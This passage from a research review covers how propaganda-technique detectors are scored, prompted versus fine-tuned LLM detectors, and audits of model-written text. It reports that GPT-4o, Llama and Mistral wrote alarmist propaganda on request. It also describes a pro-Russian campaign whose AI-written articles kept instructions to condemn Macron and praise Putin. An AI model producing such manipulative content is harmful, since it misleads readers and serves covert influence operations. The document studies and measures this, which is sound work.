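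F1 scores also depend on how they are averaged. Micro-averaged F1 pools every decision, so common techniques such as loaded language dominate it. Macro-averaged F1 gives each category equal weight, so poor results on rare techniques pull it down. For yes-or-no labels, some researchers average the F1 for "propaganda" with the F1 for "not propaganda". *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) does this for a collection of English and Arabic news sentences and social media posts, and a coin flip scores 0.47 on its English texts. The 2019 sentence score of 61 counts only the propaganda class, so a score of 0.66 on the *ProBel* test cannot be read as an improvement on it.

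The same classifier can score very differently on different test sets, even when the measure is the same. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a classifier on their enlarged English collection and tested it on two sets of English texts, a new set and the older set it extends. The classifier scored 0.711 on the new set and 0.593 on the older one.

The share of positive examples in the test set also has a large effect on F1. The invented loaded-language detector has an F1 of 0.56 on text where 10% of sentences contain the technique, but it would have an F1 of 0.78 on a test set where half of them do. One team's average F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when it moved from phrases to sentences. Its setup also used undersampling, which discards examples from the larger class, and augmentation, which creates extra examples of the rarer one. These steps are harmless in training, but balancing the test set as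 well would inflate the score. Unless the test set kept its natural balance, the team's rise in F1 is weak evidence of how much easier sentences are than phrases.

### Detectors that only need a prompt

A prompted detector needs no labelled training data. The user gives a general language model definitions of the techniques, perhaps some examples, and the text to check, and asks for an answer in a fixed format. To mark spans, the model may copy out the text and tag each instance, or list quoted phrases with their labels. A program reads the answer, and this step fails if the model misquotes a phrase or adds an unwanted explanation.

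The answers also depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B mark and label spans in tweets five times, shuffling the order of the definitions and examples each time. All five runs gave the same technique labels in only 81% of cases. An auditor should therefore fix the prompt before the audit begins and publish it with the results.

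Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023), in *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*, asked GPT-4 which of fourteen propaganda techniques appeared in each of 75 news articles. GPT-4 had an F1 of 58.1, fairly close to the 63.4 of a fine-tuned classifier. The comparison is uneven because the classifier read inputs cut to 120 tokens, far shorter than a typical article in the corpus.

Jose and Greenstadt reached a much more negative conclusion in 2024, when they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to extract phrases that used any of six techniques. With the best prompts, GPT-4 scored an average F1 of 0.16 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.14, while their fine-tuned baseline, ApplicaAI's system, scored 0.67.

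Most of this gap probably comes from comparing different tasks. The baseline's figures match those ApplicaAI achieved on SemEval-2020's development set when naming the technique in spans it was given, whereas the language models had to find the phrases themselves. The 2019 multi-granularity network, which also had to find them, averaged 0.14. So GPT-4 did about as well as an older fine-tuned system on the harder task, and both did poorly.

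### Too many flags

Sprenkamp and colleagues' result also looks less impressive because GPT-4's F1 was only seven points higher than that of a dummy system that assigns every technique to every article. With 75 articles and fourteen techniques, there are 1,050 possible labels, and the published percentages imply that 358 of them are correct. The dummy system would therefore have a precision of 34%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 51.

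The figures from Creanga and colleagues fit the same total, so the same dummy score applies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about thirteen points above it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 61.0 with a plain prompt. Asking it to explain each choice as well raised its recall from 71% to 95% but lowered its precision from 54% to 37%, leaving its F1 at 52.9, barely above the dummy score. With that prompt, it assigned about 88% of all possible labels, which would make it useless for comparing one text with another.

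*Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent* (Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak, 2025) reports the same tendency. It describes an entry in the 2025 Slavic shared task, which used parliamentary debates and social media posts instead of news. The researchers asked a model a separate yes-or-no question about each of the 25 techniques, which gave it 25 chances to raise a false alarm on every passage. With prompts alone, GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.15, so about 85 of every 100 flags disagreed with the gold labels. Two smaller open models had a precision of 0.11.

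Stähelin and colleagues examined which words caused false positives in tweets about the war in Ukraine. Models without fine-tuning reacted strongly to words such as "Nazi", "genocide" and "terrorist", even when the tweet was reporting or criticising someone else's words. This matters for chatbots because people often ask them about wars and extremism, and those words may be necessary for an accurate answer.

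Over-flagging is common but not universal. In Creanga and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus had a precision of 64% and a recall of only 41%, so it missed more than it wrongly flagged. Asking for reasoning made GPT-4.1 flag more, but in Sprenkamp and colleagues' study it made GPT-4 more selective. An auditor therefore has to measure a prompted detector's errors for the particular model and prompt, rather than assume that it overcounts.

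### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's false alarms, but it can also make the model miss more techniques. Sawiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write explanations for the gold labels and then trained the same model on them. They included more examples without a technique than with one to discourage false alarms. Precision rose from 0.15 to 0.38, but recall fell from 0.78 to 0.26, meaning the fine-tuned model missed about three-quarters of the instances.

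The team also had the model rewrite the technique definitions based on its own mistakes, which increased their average length from 564 to 1,733 characters. Combined with fine-tuning, the longer definitions recovered some of the lost recall and gave the team its best system. That system had the highest macro-averaged F1 in the contest for Croatian and the second-highest for Bulgarian, Polish and Slovene, though a system in this field can rank at the top and still have a high error rate.

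Stähelin and colleagues tested hierarchical prompting, in which the model first names the most prominent technique in a tweet and then the broad group it belongs to. Without fine-tuning, this often gave worse results than asking for the group directly, perhaps because an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the answer. After fine-tuning on just 210 tweets, all four models did better with hierarchical prompting. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 0.60 to 0.66 on an F1 score weighted by how common each group is.

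The benefit depended on the labels. On the researchers' more ambiguous intent labels, the method improved the same weighted F1 for only one of the four fine-tuned models, GPT-4.1-nano, although the abstract describes it as especially helpful there. The test set contained only 200 tweets, half of them propaganda, so small differences deserve little weight.

A well-chosen prompt can sometimes do as well as fine-tuning. Afroz and colleagues tested systems on finding and naming spans in the SemEval-2020 news corpus. A fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2, an open model, averaged 0.235. Without fine-tuning, the same model averaged 0.233 with a prompt optimised automatically by GEPA. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.17 and 0.22 with ordinary prompts. Afroz and colleagues measured overlap differently from the 2019 study, so these scores don't show whether detectors have improved since the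 2019 network, which scored a similar 22.58 on a 100-point scale.

### How well do newer models do?

Kmainasi and colleagues tested more recent models in August 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to decide whether each text contained any of 23 techniques. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 for the English texts:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.470 |
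| GPT-5, prompted | 0.657 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.735 |

A small open model from 2024 did slightly better than GPT-5 with a prompt, so general ability evidently doesn't determine how well a model does this task. In Arabic, GPT-5 did better, scoring 0.646, while the prompted Qwen model scored 0.439, which is worse than a coin flip. Fine-tuning produced the best result in both languages.

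The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of decisions from the same annotation project, so it could learn how strong a phrase had to be before these annotators marked it. That gave it an advantage over GPT-5, which was given only the instructions and definitions, but the advantage has little to do with understanding rhetoric. Agreement among annotators was low, so some of GPT-5's "errors" may be reasonable readings that a different team would have accepted. A known and stable threshold is still useful for an audit, even if it is one project's convention.

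The finer tasks remained difficult. On finding and naming spans, fine-tuned models scored at most 0.255 in English and 0.421 in Arabic. The three most common techniques cover 95% of the Arabic propaganda texts but 67% of the English ones, which may partly explain the difference in scores.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had successors by December 2026, so these results do not show how accurately the strongest current models detect propaganda techniques in news. The same is true of the older results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

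### Human and model annotations side by side

All the scores so far are computed as if the human labels were correct. In *Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models*, Sabol and Horák (2025) instead asked people to judge the human and model annotations by the same criteria. They started with a collection of Czech news articles in which annotators had typically marked only one example of a technique, even when it occurred more than once.

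For each device, the researchers chose 20 paragraphs that used it and 10 that didn't. The devices included labelling, fear-mongering and demonisation, as well as neutral features such as citing a source. Two models, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, looked for one device at a time. Two reviewers then judged whether each passage the models marked fitted the device's definition.

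Added up across all devices, the reviewers' verdicts were:

| Annotations by | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 399 | 67 | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 403 | 83 | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 332 | 176 | 65.4% |

GPT-OSS came within three percentage points of the human annotators. DeepSeek R1 did worse, partly because it sometimes altered the text or added explanations, which broke the format. The reviewers also rejected about one in seven of the human annotations, so they would have found mistakes even in the output of a detector that reproduced the original labels perfectly.

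GPT-OSS marked 91 passages that the human annotators had not, and missed 88 that they had. Conventional scoring would count all 91 as false positives. The high acceptance rate suggests that many were genuine, but the published verdicts do not separate these 91 from the passages that overlapped with human annotations, so exactly how many were genuine is unknown.

The study has other limits. The reviewers could tell who had made each annotation by its colour (yellow for human, blue for model and red for overlaps). Agreement between reviewers was modest, with an average kappa of 0.38 for the GPT-OSS comparison and 0.43 for DeepSeek R1. The scoring rules accepted passages that were too long, which favours a model that marks more text than it should. People may also accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have made themselves. Sahitaj and colleagues found that annotators agreed more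 and worked faster when they first saw a language model's spans, which could mean that the spans helped them notice real techniques or nudged them all towards the same answer.

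## Are loaded language, fear appeals and false dilemmas equally easy to detect?

On news articles, detectors score much higher on loaded language than on appeals to fear or false dilemmas. Part of the gap exists only because loaded language is so common, which raises F1 even when a detector is no better at recognising it. The rest exists because loaded language usually shows in the wording, while the other two can depend on facts that the text doesn't contain.

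### What the wording can show

Each row of the table pairs an acceptable invented sentence with an objectionable one.

| Device | Acceptable | Objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | The landlord raised the rent by 8% in May. | The landlord bled his tenants for another 8% in May. |
| Appeal to fear | Don't mix bleach with ammonia, because the fumes can kill you. | Don't drink treated tap water, because the chlorine can kill you. |
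| False dilemma | Either you catch the nine o'clock ferry or you sleep on the island. | Either the town builds a bridge or the islanders stay cut off every winter. |

A reader can recognize the loaded language in "bled his tenants" without knowing anything about the landlord, because the phrase suggests cruelty and "raised the rent" does not.

Strong words are still an imperfect guide. In "the court convicted him of torture", "torture" is just the name of the crime. *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) quotes the phrase "She's a big fan of torture" from the contest's news data, which annotators had labelled as exaggeration and name-calling but not as loaded language. When Afroz and colleagues examined errors on Indian news articles, they found that a model had flagged "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a passage where annotators had marked nothing. It also missed a sentence that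 mocked a promise of citizenship as "just a lollipop and a show-off", which contains no especially harsh words.

Both warnings give advice and then cite a deadly threat as the reason for it. The only difference is that bleach and ammonia do produce dangerous fumes when mixed, while the chlorine in treated tap water is far too dilute to kill anyone.

In the news corpora, a true threat can still count as an appeal to fear, so a detector that learned their definition perfectly could flag both warnings. An auditor who wants to count only baseless fear appeals has to check the facts separately. It is easier to tell from the text whether the threat supports a conclusion, although the conclusion may be implied or appear several sentences later.

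The ferry sentence is fair if the nine o'clock ferry is the last one and nobody has another boat. The bridge sentence is a false dilemma because the town could, for example, buy a ferry that runs in winter. Neither sentence shows whether other options exist, and both use "either" and "or", so a detector that reacts to those words will flag both.

The same detector will miss false dilemmas in other forms. The annotation instructions that Da San Martino and colleagues published with the 2020 contest include this example: "I thought you were a good person, but you weren't at church today." The sentence implies that people either go to church or are bad, but it doesn't present a choice.

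Whether a sentence is a false dilemma can also depend on context. If a chatbot explains over three paragraphs why a winter ferry, a tunnel and an air service would all fail, its final sentence about the bridge may be a reasonable conclusion. A detector that classifies one sentence at a time would still label it a false dilemma.

### Scores for each device on news

The table below gives F1 scores out of 100 from four groups of researchers. It covers three tasks of increasing difficulty, so scores are comparable only within a task.

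For naming the technique in a supplied span, the comparison includes the two best systems from the 2020 contest and the one described in *CyberWallE at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Blaschke, Korniyenko and Tureski, 2020). Their scores reflect the organisers' later correction to the scoring software. The scores for listing the techniques in a whole article come from Sprenkamp and colleagues and from Creanga and colleagues. Those for finding and naming spans come from Jose and Greenstadt, who did not test false dilemmas.

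The training counts are approximate and come from the 2019 contest, where Da San Martino and colleagues counted the instances in 350 training articles. The 2020 training set had 371 articles.

| System | Training examples (loaded / fear / dilemma) | Loaded language | Appeal to fear | False dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name a supplied span** | | | | |
| ApplicaAI, 2020 | about 2,115 / 239 / 109 | 78 | 47 | 51 |
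| aschern, 2020 | same | 78 | 42 | 54 |
| Blaschke and colleagues, 2020 | same | 76 | 40 | 26 |
| **List techniques in an article** | | | | |
| GPT-4, 2023 | one of each, in the prompt | 93 | 53 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | none | 95 | 48 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 95 | 63 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 94 | 64 | 29 |
| **Find and name spans** | | | | |
| Multi-granularity network, 2019 | about 2,115 / 239 / 109 | 40 | 9 | – |
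| GPT-4, best prompt overall | none | 22 | 9 | – |

Loaded language has the highest score in every row. Its scores of 93 to 95 are less impressive than they look, because a program that answered "loaded language" for every article would also score well. Most of the 75 test articles contain loaded language, and annotators marked about 320 instances of it, more than four per article.

A program that reported a false dilemma in every article would have an F1 of at most 45, because the 75 articles contain about 22 false dilemmas and so at most 22 articles have one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below that limit, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored just above it. For appeals to fear, with 44 instances, the limit is 74, which no model in the table reached. If some articles contain several instances, as is likely, the program's actual scores would be lower than these limits.

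Scores for false dilemmas are also unstable because there are so few instances. Among the top six systems in the 2020 contest, scores ranged only from 38 to 47 for appeals to fear, but from 9 to 54 for false dilemmas. The aschern team scored 32 on false dilemmas on the development set and 54 on the test set.

A low score may not reflect the model's judgement. When Sprenkamp and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, its scores for appeals to fear and false dilemmas both fell from above 50 to zero. They took such zeros to mean that the model could not reason about these concepts.

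Their results suggest a simpler cause. A program may have cut each line of the answer at the first hyphen to separate the label from the explanation. Four of the fourteen technique labels contain a hyphen ("Appeal_to_fear-prejudice", "Black-and-White_Fallacy", "Flag-Waving" and "Thought-terminating_Cliches"), and all four fell to zero, while every other technique that had scored above zero stayed above it. An auditor who sees a zero for one technique should read some raw answers before concluding that the model can't recognise it.

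### Is the problem rarity or difficulty?

A rare technique gives a classifier fewer examples to learn from. Sprenkamp and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on the news corpus. It scored 74 on loaded language, 9 on appeals to fear and 13 on false dilemmas. They noticed that their fine-tuned models tended to predict the labels that were most common in training. Jose and Greenstadt fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each technique. This raised F1 for loaded language from 0.20 to 0.28, but F1 for appeals to fear fell from 0.04 to 0.03.

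A shortage of training examples can't be the whole explanation, because models given only a prompt also did best on loaded language. A technique's rarity also lowers F1 directly, even if the detector itself doesn't change. The invented detector from the first section has an F1 of 0.56 when 10% of sentences contain the technique, but only 0.23 when 2% do.

Recall avoids this problem because it depends only on the real instances. Blaschke and colleagues measured how much of each technique their span-finding system recovered, whether or not another system could later name it:

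| Technique | Share of all instances | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 30.6% | 71% |
| Doubt | 6.2% | 47% |
| Appeal to fear | 4.4% | 63% |
| Slogans | 3.7% | 75% |
| False dilemma | 2.1% | 47% |

On this measure, appeals to fear score only eight points below loaded language. Rarity doesn't predict the order either. Slogans are about eight times rarer than loaded language, but the system found a slightly larger share of them. Doubt is more common than appeals to fear, but the system missed a larger share of it. Blaschke and colleagues suggest that short spans are easier to recover in full, which may raise the score for loaded language. Length can't explain why false dilemmas are harder to find than appeals to fear, since the two have almost the same average length in the news corpus.

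A simple classifier that Piskorski and colleagues trained on Bulgarian parliamentary debates provides a more direct test of how well techniques can be identified from wording alone. It used only sequences of three to five characters from a supplied span, with no surrounding text and no pretraining on general text.

| Technique in the Bulgarian debates | Instances | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 363 | 0.60 |
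| Exaggeration or minimisation | 164 | 0.14 |
| Obfuscation | 145 | 0.14 |
| Conversation killer | 129 | 0.46 |
| False dilemma | 89 | 0.10 |
| Appeal to fear | 86 | 0.10 |

The classifier did badly on both appeals to fear and false dilemmas. It did much better on conversation killers, which are phrases that shut down discussion, such as "it is what it is". They are slightly rarer than obfuscation but were much easier to detect, probably because speakers reuse the same phrases. The data come from debates, not news, but they show that techniques with similar numbers of examples can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect.

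A stronger classifier, a fine-tuned language model that labelled whole sentences, had an F1 of 0.40 for appeals to fear in the same debates and 0.20 for false dilemmas. It had similar numbers of training sentences for each, 70 and 64. The difference in scores is only weak evidence that false dilemmas are harder to detect, because the test set had just 13 sentences with appeals to fear and 12 with false dilemmas. The classifier could have got these scores by correctly labelling four of the first kind and two of the second.

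### Finding a false dilemma and naming it

False dilemmas seem harder to find than appeals to fear, but easier to label once found. Blaschke and colleagues' system overlooked false dilemmas more often than appeals to fear. But when the contest organisers supplied the span, the three best systems of 2020 all did better on false dilemmas, even though these had fewer than half as many training examples. This is probably because a false dilemma often has a distinctive form, while an appeal to fear is easily mistaken for something else. Blaschke and colleagues' classifier labelled 36% of appeals to fear as loaded language. Frightening words are often loaded too, and loaded language is the most common label, which makes it a reasonable guess in unclear cases.

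If a detector labels fear appeals as loaded language, an audit will overcount loaded language and undercount fear appeals, even if the detector finds every passage that uses either technique. Merging the two into a single category of emotional wording would remove that error, but the auditor could no longer say how often a model used fear to support a conclusion.

The relative difficulty of these techniques is different for people than for these classifiers. In the annotations for the 2023 contest, when two annotators marked almost the same passage, they disagreed on its label far more often for false dilemmas than for appeals to fear. The classifiers may therefore succeed at labelling false dilemmas partly because some are clear "either/or" sentences, and may still mislabel the less obvious ones.

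### Do collections of logical fallacies help?

Two well-known fallacy datasets, LOGIC (2022) and MAFALDA (2024), label false dilemmas as a type of fallacy. MAFALDA merges several earlier datasets. Both could supply the examples that the news corpora lack.

The examples may be too easy, however. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) uses language models to extract patterns of faulty reasoning from LOGIC, a collection chosen partly because its sentences have a straightforward structure. The paper acknowledges that these sentences do not cover the full range of fallacies. A detector could do well on them and still miss a false dilemma spread over two paragraphs of a chatbot's answer.

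These collections also can't replace the news corpora for measuring a detector's errors. Loaded language is word choice, not a reasoning error, so an auditor needs another source of examples for it. And if every item in a test is a fallacy, the test can't show how often a detector flags sound reasoning. The news corpora include thousands of sentences in which annotators marked nothing, so an auditor can at least estimate the false positive rate on news.

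The methods that fallacy researchers have developed may be more useful to an auditor than the collections themselves. *Follow My Lead* (2025) breaks the description of each fallacy into a series of yes-or-no questions. It reports substantial improvements in fallacy classification for models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a false dilemma, the questions might be:

1. Does the text limit the reader to certain options?
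2. Does it imply that there are no others?
3. Is there another realistic option?

Answering the third question takes knowledge that the wording doesn't supply. If the detector must also name the missing option, a person can check its answer. For the bridge sentence, the answer "a ferry that runs in winter" would support the flag. In the nine o'clock ferry example, a detector with the information that this is the last ferry should find no other option and withdraw the flag.

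*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that tests how robust language models are against fallacious arguments. A model might resist a false dilemma in a user's message and still fail to label one in a news article, so a good result on LoFa would not show that it can detect fallacies.

An auditor can test a detector for these weaknesses by writing a few dozen matched pairs like those at the start of this section, but on the audit's topics. If the detector flags the ferry sentence as often as the bridge sentence, its "false dilemma" count is a count of two-way choices. If it flags both the bleach warning and the tap water warning, the auditor should report the result as "warnings used to support advice", because many of the warnings may be justified.

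## What have audits of model-written text found?

Language models use loaded language, appeals to fear and similar devices heavily when asked to write propaganda, and sparingly when asked for neutral news. The best evidence comes from an experiment on three models released in 2024 and early 2025. Researchers know much less about answers to ordinary questions, where the user asks for neither propaganda nor neutrality. The tests closest to ordinary use mostly measure political slant instead of rhetorical devices.

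### Articles written to order

In the March 2026 experiment used earlier to illustrate the steps of an audit, Jose and colleagues built two detectors by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

The first detector labels whole articles as propaganda or not. The researchers trained it on 485 propaganda articles and 359 others, and it had an F1 of 0.98 on its test articles. That score may overstate how well it detects propaganda, because it could partly succeed by telling two source collections apart. About 72% of the propaganda examples came from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, while about 96% of the others came from QProp.

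The second detector has six sentence classifiers, one each for loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear, doubt, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving (playing on national or group feeling). To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a sentence only if a classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.90. They did not train a classifier for false dilemmas, so the experiment has no figures for them.

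The 1,000 thesis statements came from 553 news articles that the first detector had labelled propaganda and 447 that it had not. One thesis, for example, is that disagreements about customs make the Brexit negotiations uncertain. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (the small version, with 8 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3 then turned theses into articles. One prompt asked for a one-sided article in an urgent, propagandistic style. The other asked for objective news and told the model to remove charged language. The table shows the share of articles that the first detector labelled propaganda:

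| Model | Asked for propaganda | Asked for neutral news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

The middle column mainly measures whether a model does what the prompt asks. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 99% even when the researchers first gave it a general instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda.

OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the propaganda prompt, so the high rates apply only to the models that complied. GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI, did comply, so an auditor who tests one model cannot assume that others from the same company behave the same way.

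The last column shows how often the detector flagged articles that the models had been explicitly told to write without propaganda. A flagged article is therefore either a failure to follow the instruction or a detector error, so the column doesn't measure how often these models write propaganda unasked. Llama's figure represents 80 of 553 articles, and 553 is also the number of theses that came from propaganda articles. If Llama's neutral articles all began with those theses, some of the slant may have come from the source material. Mistral's figure represents 49 of only 200 articles.

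On neutral text, the article-level detector's flags are also only weakly related to the number of techniques the other detector finds. Llama's flagged neutral articles contained an average of 2.6 technique instances, compared with 2.2 in its unflagged ones. For Mistral, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Llama averaged 24.1 instances per article when the researchers asked it for propaganda in a later part of the study, which tested whether further training could reduce such output. An article-level flag on neutral text is therefore poor evidence that the text contains many propaganda techniques.

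### Models beside human writers

Jose and colleagues used the sentence classifiers to compare the models' propaganda with human-written propaganda from news sites. The published test statistics imply that each group contained about 100 articles.

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | more than humans | more | more |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more |
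| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | more | more |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | no clear difference | twice as much |
| Name-calling | no clear difference | a third as much | about half as much |

The prompt told the models to be extreme and passionate, whereas the human articles are whatever partisan outlets published, so these ratios do not show that GPT-4o is naturally more alarmist than a human propagandist. A fairer comparison would give human writers the same instructions. The ratios are also based on counts per article, so any difference in length between the human and model articles would affect them.

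The pattern reversed on neutral news, where all three models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than the human-written articles that were not propaganda. Their use of fear appeals did not clearly differ from that in the human-written articles, and Llama and Mistral used more flag-waving.

GPT-4o's output changed most with the prompt. For loaded language, the statistic comparing its propaganda and neutral articles has the highest value possible for two groups of 100. If the groups were that size, every propaganda article had more flagged instances than every neutral one. A figure for loaded language in GPT-4o therefore means very little unless the auditor also reports the prompt.

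### The check by three experts

The three experts who checked the detectors could not see the detectors' labels. One expert (A) read all 200 Llama articles, and the other two (B and C) read 100 each. Two of the three co-wrote the study, and the third worked in the same laboratory.

The kappa between the detector and each expert on whether an article was propaganda ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. The experts agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.81 to 0.85. This may be partly because the same three experts had labelled some of the detector's training articles, so it had learned their standard.

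Even so, Expert A rejected 13 of the 85 articles that the detector had flagged, while B and C together rejected only 3. The detector wrongly flags about 10% of clean articles by A's labels and under 3% by the others'. If A's standard is right and the 10% rate holds for neutral prompts, most of the 14.4% of Llama's neutral articles that were flagged could be false alarms.

For the techniques, the researchers compared how many instances the experts and the detector found in each article. They used weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in counts more than small ones, and treated all counts of four or more as equal.

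| Technique | Agreement between experts | Agreement between detector and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Name-calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

For loaded language, the detector agreed with the experts about as well as the experts did with each other, which is close to the best possible result by this measure.

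The experts agreed with each other more about appeals to fear than about almost any other technique, so the texts were evidently clear enough to judge, but the detector's count often differed from theirs. The experts disagreed among themselves about doubt, which the researchers dropped, and the detector did even worse on it.

The check has gaps that affect the comparison with human writers. The experts read only Llama's articles, but the most striking ratios are GPT-4o's. The finding that GPT-4o used fear appeals four times as much as human writers depends on a classifier that agreed only moderately with the experts, and that agreement was measured on another model's text. The check also treats four instances and twelve as the same, so it cannot confirm a ratio between two high counts. Nor would it reveal whether the classifier and the experts reached the same total by marking different sentences.

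### Earthquakes, sugar prices and quoted insults

Jose and colleagues also read through sentences that the classifiers had flagged. Several of the errors would be common in ordinary answers:

- The name-calling classifier flags insults that the text only reports. One example is a sentence about fans who called a goalkeeper "useless".
- The loaded-language classifier flags stock phrases of business reporting, such as sugar prices "languishing at multi-year lows".
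- The flag-waving classifier reacts to phrases such as "our state", even in a message of relief after an earthquake.
- The fear classifier struggles to separate fear appeals from factual reports of danger. It flagged a sentence saying that many people wondered when a major earthquake would strike the west coast.
- The doubt classifier mostly flags questions.

Some of the sentences the researchers present as correct are also debatable. They illustrate fear appeals with "It's a lawless mob, filled with criminals and terrorists", which could just as well be name-calling. Another example describes the United States "on the brink of a catastrophic military conflict". That is frightening, but the sentence alone doesn't show what the fear is meant to support. The count of fear appeals might be better described as a count of frightening sentences.

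False positives matter less in an article written as propaganda, because it contains many real instances of propaganda techniques. In a calm answer about earthquake safety, they could account for nearly all the flags.

### Rewrites marked by hand

Human annotators can avoid some of these errors. For *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025) marked persuasion techniques by hand, using the list from the 2023 European guidelines. They ignored direct quotations, so an insult that an article only quotes would not count.

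One audit started with 19 human-written articles published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fact-checkers had rated the articles half true or mixed, and each promoted one side to benefit a person or group. The researchers then asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral's Le Chat, and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates) to rewrite every article in a stronger and more persuasive tone, which produced 95 rewrites.

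On average, all five chatbots used more propaganda techniques in their rewrites than the original texts did. Grok and DeepSeek increased them most, and Le Chat and Falcon least. The most common addition was loaded language, nearly all of it negative, such as "chilling development". Appeals to authority and appeals to fear or prejudice also increased. Name-calling and other less common techniques declined, which made the rewrites more alike than the originals were.

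Greater length doesn't explain the increase. The word counts work out at about 465 words per original and 442 per rewrite.

But the results are preliminary. Only one person had annotated the texts, and the published account gives no rates. It also doesn't mention hiding from the annotator which texts were rewrites, and someone who knew might look harder for techniques in them. A second annotator might also label some sentences differently. For example, the researchers list a sentence saying that an official explanation "rings hollow" as an appeal to fear or prejudice, but it could reasonably be called casting doubt.

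The study still supports part of what Jose and colleagues found. With different models and prompts and a human annotator, chatbots again added loaded language and, in most cases, appeals to fear, while relying less on name-calling. Both studies asked the chatbots to write persuasively, so neither shows whether the same patterns appear without that instruction.

### Instructions left in a real campaign

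Outside the lab, an auditor usually has the text but not the prompt. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) found part of a prompt's content in published articles. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitate news outlets and belong to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and compared them with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the French press.

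One audit measured vagueness, subjectivity, negative sentiment and quotation instead of running technique classifiers. The campaign articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative than the ordinary press, and on average 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the ordinary press. Many of the articles drew exaggerated conclusions from small events. One blamed President Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening "an already critical economic situation".

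On 50 of the 84 websites, the researchers found leftover text that a model had apparently written in reply to its instructions. One article included a complete checklist of ten instructions. The model was to rewrite an existing article without mentioning other media, condemn Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and speak well of Putin.

The checklist makes it easier to interpret the measurements. An instruction to leave out other media would by itself reduce quotation, and an instruction to condemn people would make the text more negative. Some of the differences between these articles and the press therefore come from the operator's instructions. The checklist also shows whose agenda the text was meant to serve, which a technique classifier cannot do.

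### Neutral questions, political labels

In *Analysis of LLM Bias*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked neutral questions, with no added instructions, to compare DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. A language model turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions, such as what happens to a region when local governments cooperate on cultural events. Both models answered each question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, for a total of 7,200 answers.

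| Language | DeepSeek-R1 labelled as propaganda | o3-mini-high labelled as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% |

"Propaganda" here mostly means the political line of the Chinese state. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 3 on five criteria: agreement with official ideology, selective use of information, emotional language and symbols, treatment of dissent, and official slogans. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any criterion.

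Only the third point, which concerns patriotic feeling and hostility to outsiders, resembles the techniques in the news corpora. An alarmist answer about flooding could be full of fear appeals and still score zero. The 6.83% for DeepSeek-R1 can't be compared with the 14.4% for Llama's neutral articles because the two studies defined propaganda differently.

The scoring does cover one-sided selection of examples, which technique classifiers miss. DeepSeek-R1's Simplified Chinese answer to the question about cultural events cited only Chinese projects and mentioned no failures. Its English answer cited Austin and Liverpool and included both successes and failures. This is close to card-stacking, which the newer technique lists leave out. Huang and colleagues could detect it by comparing answers to the same question in different languages.

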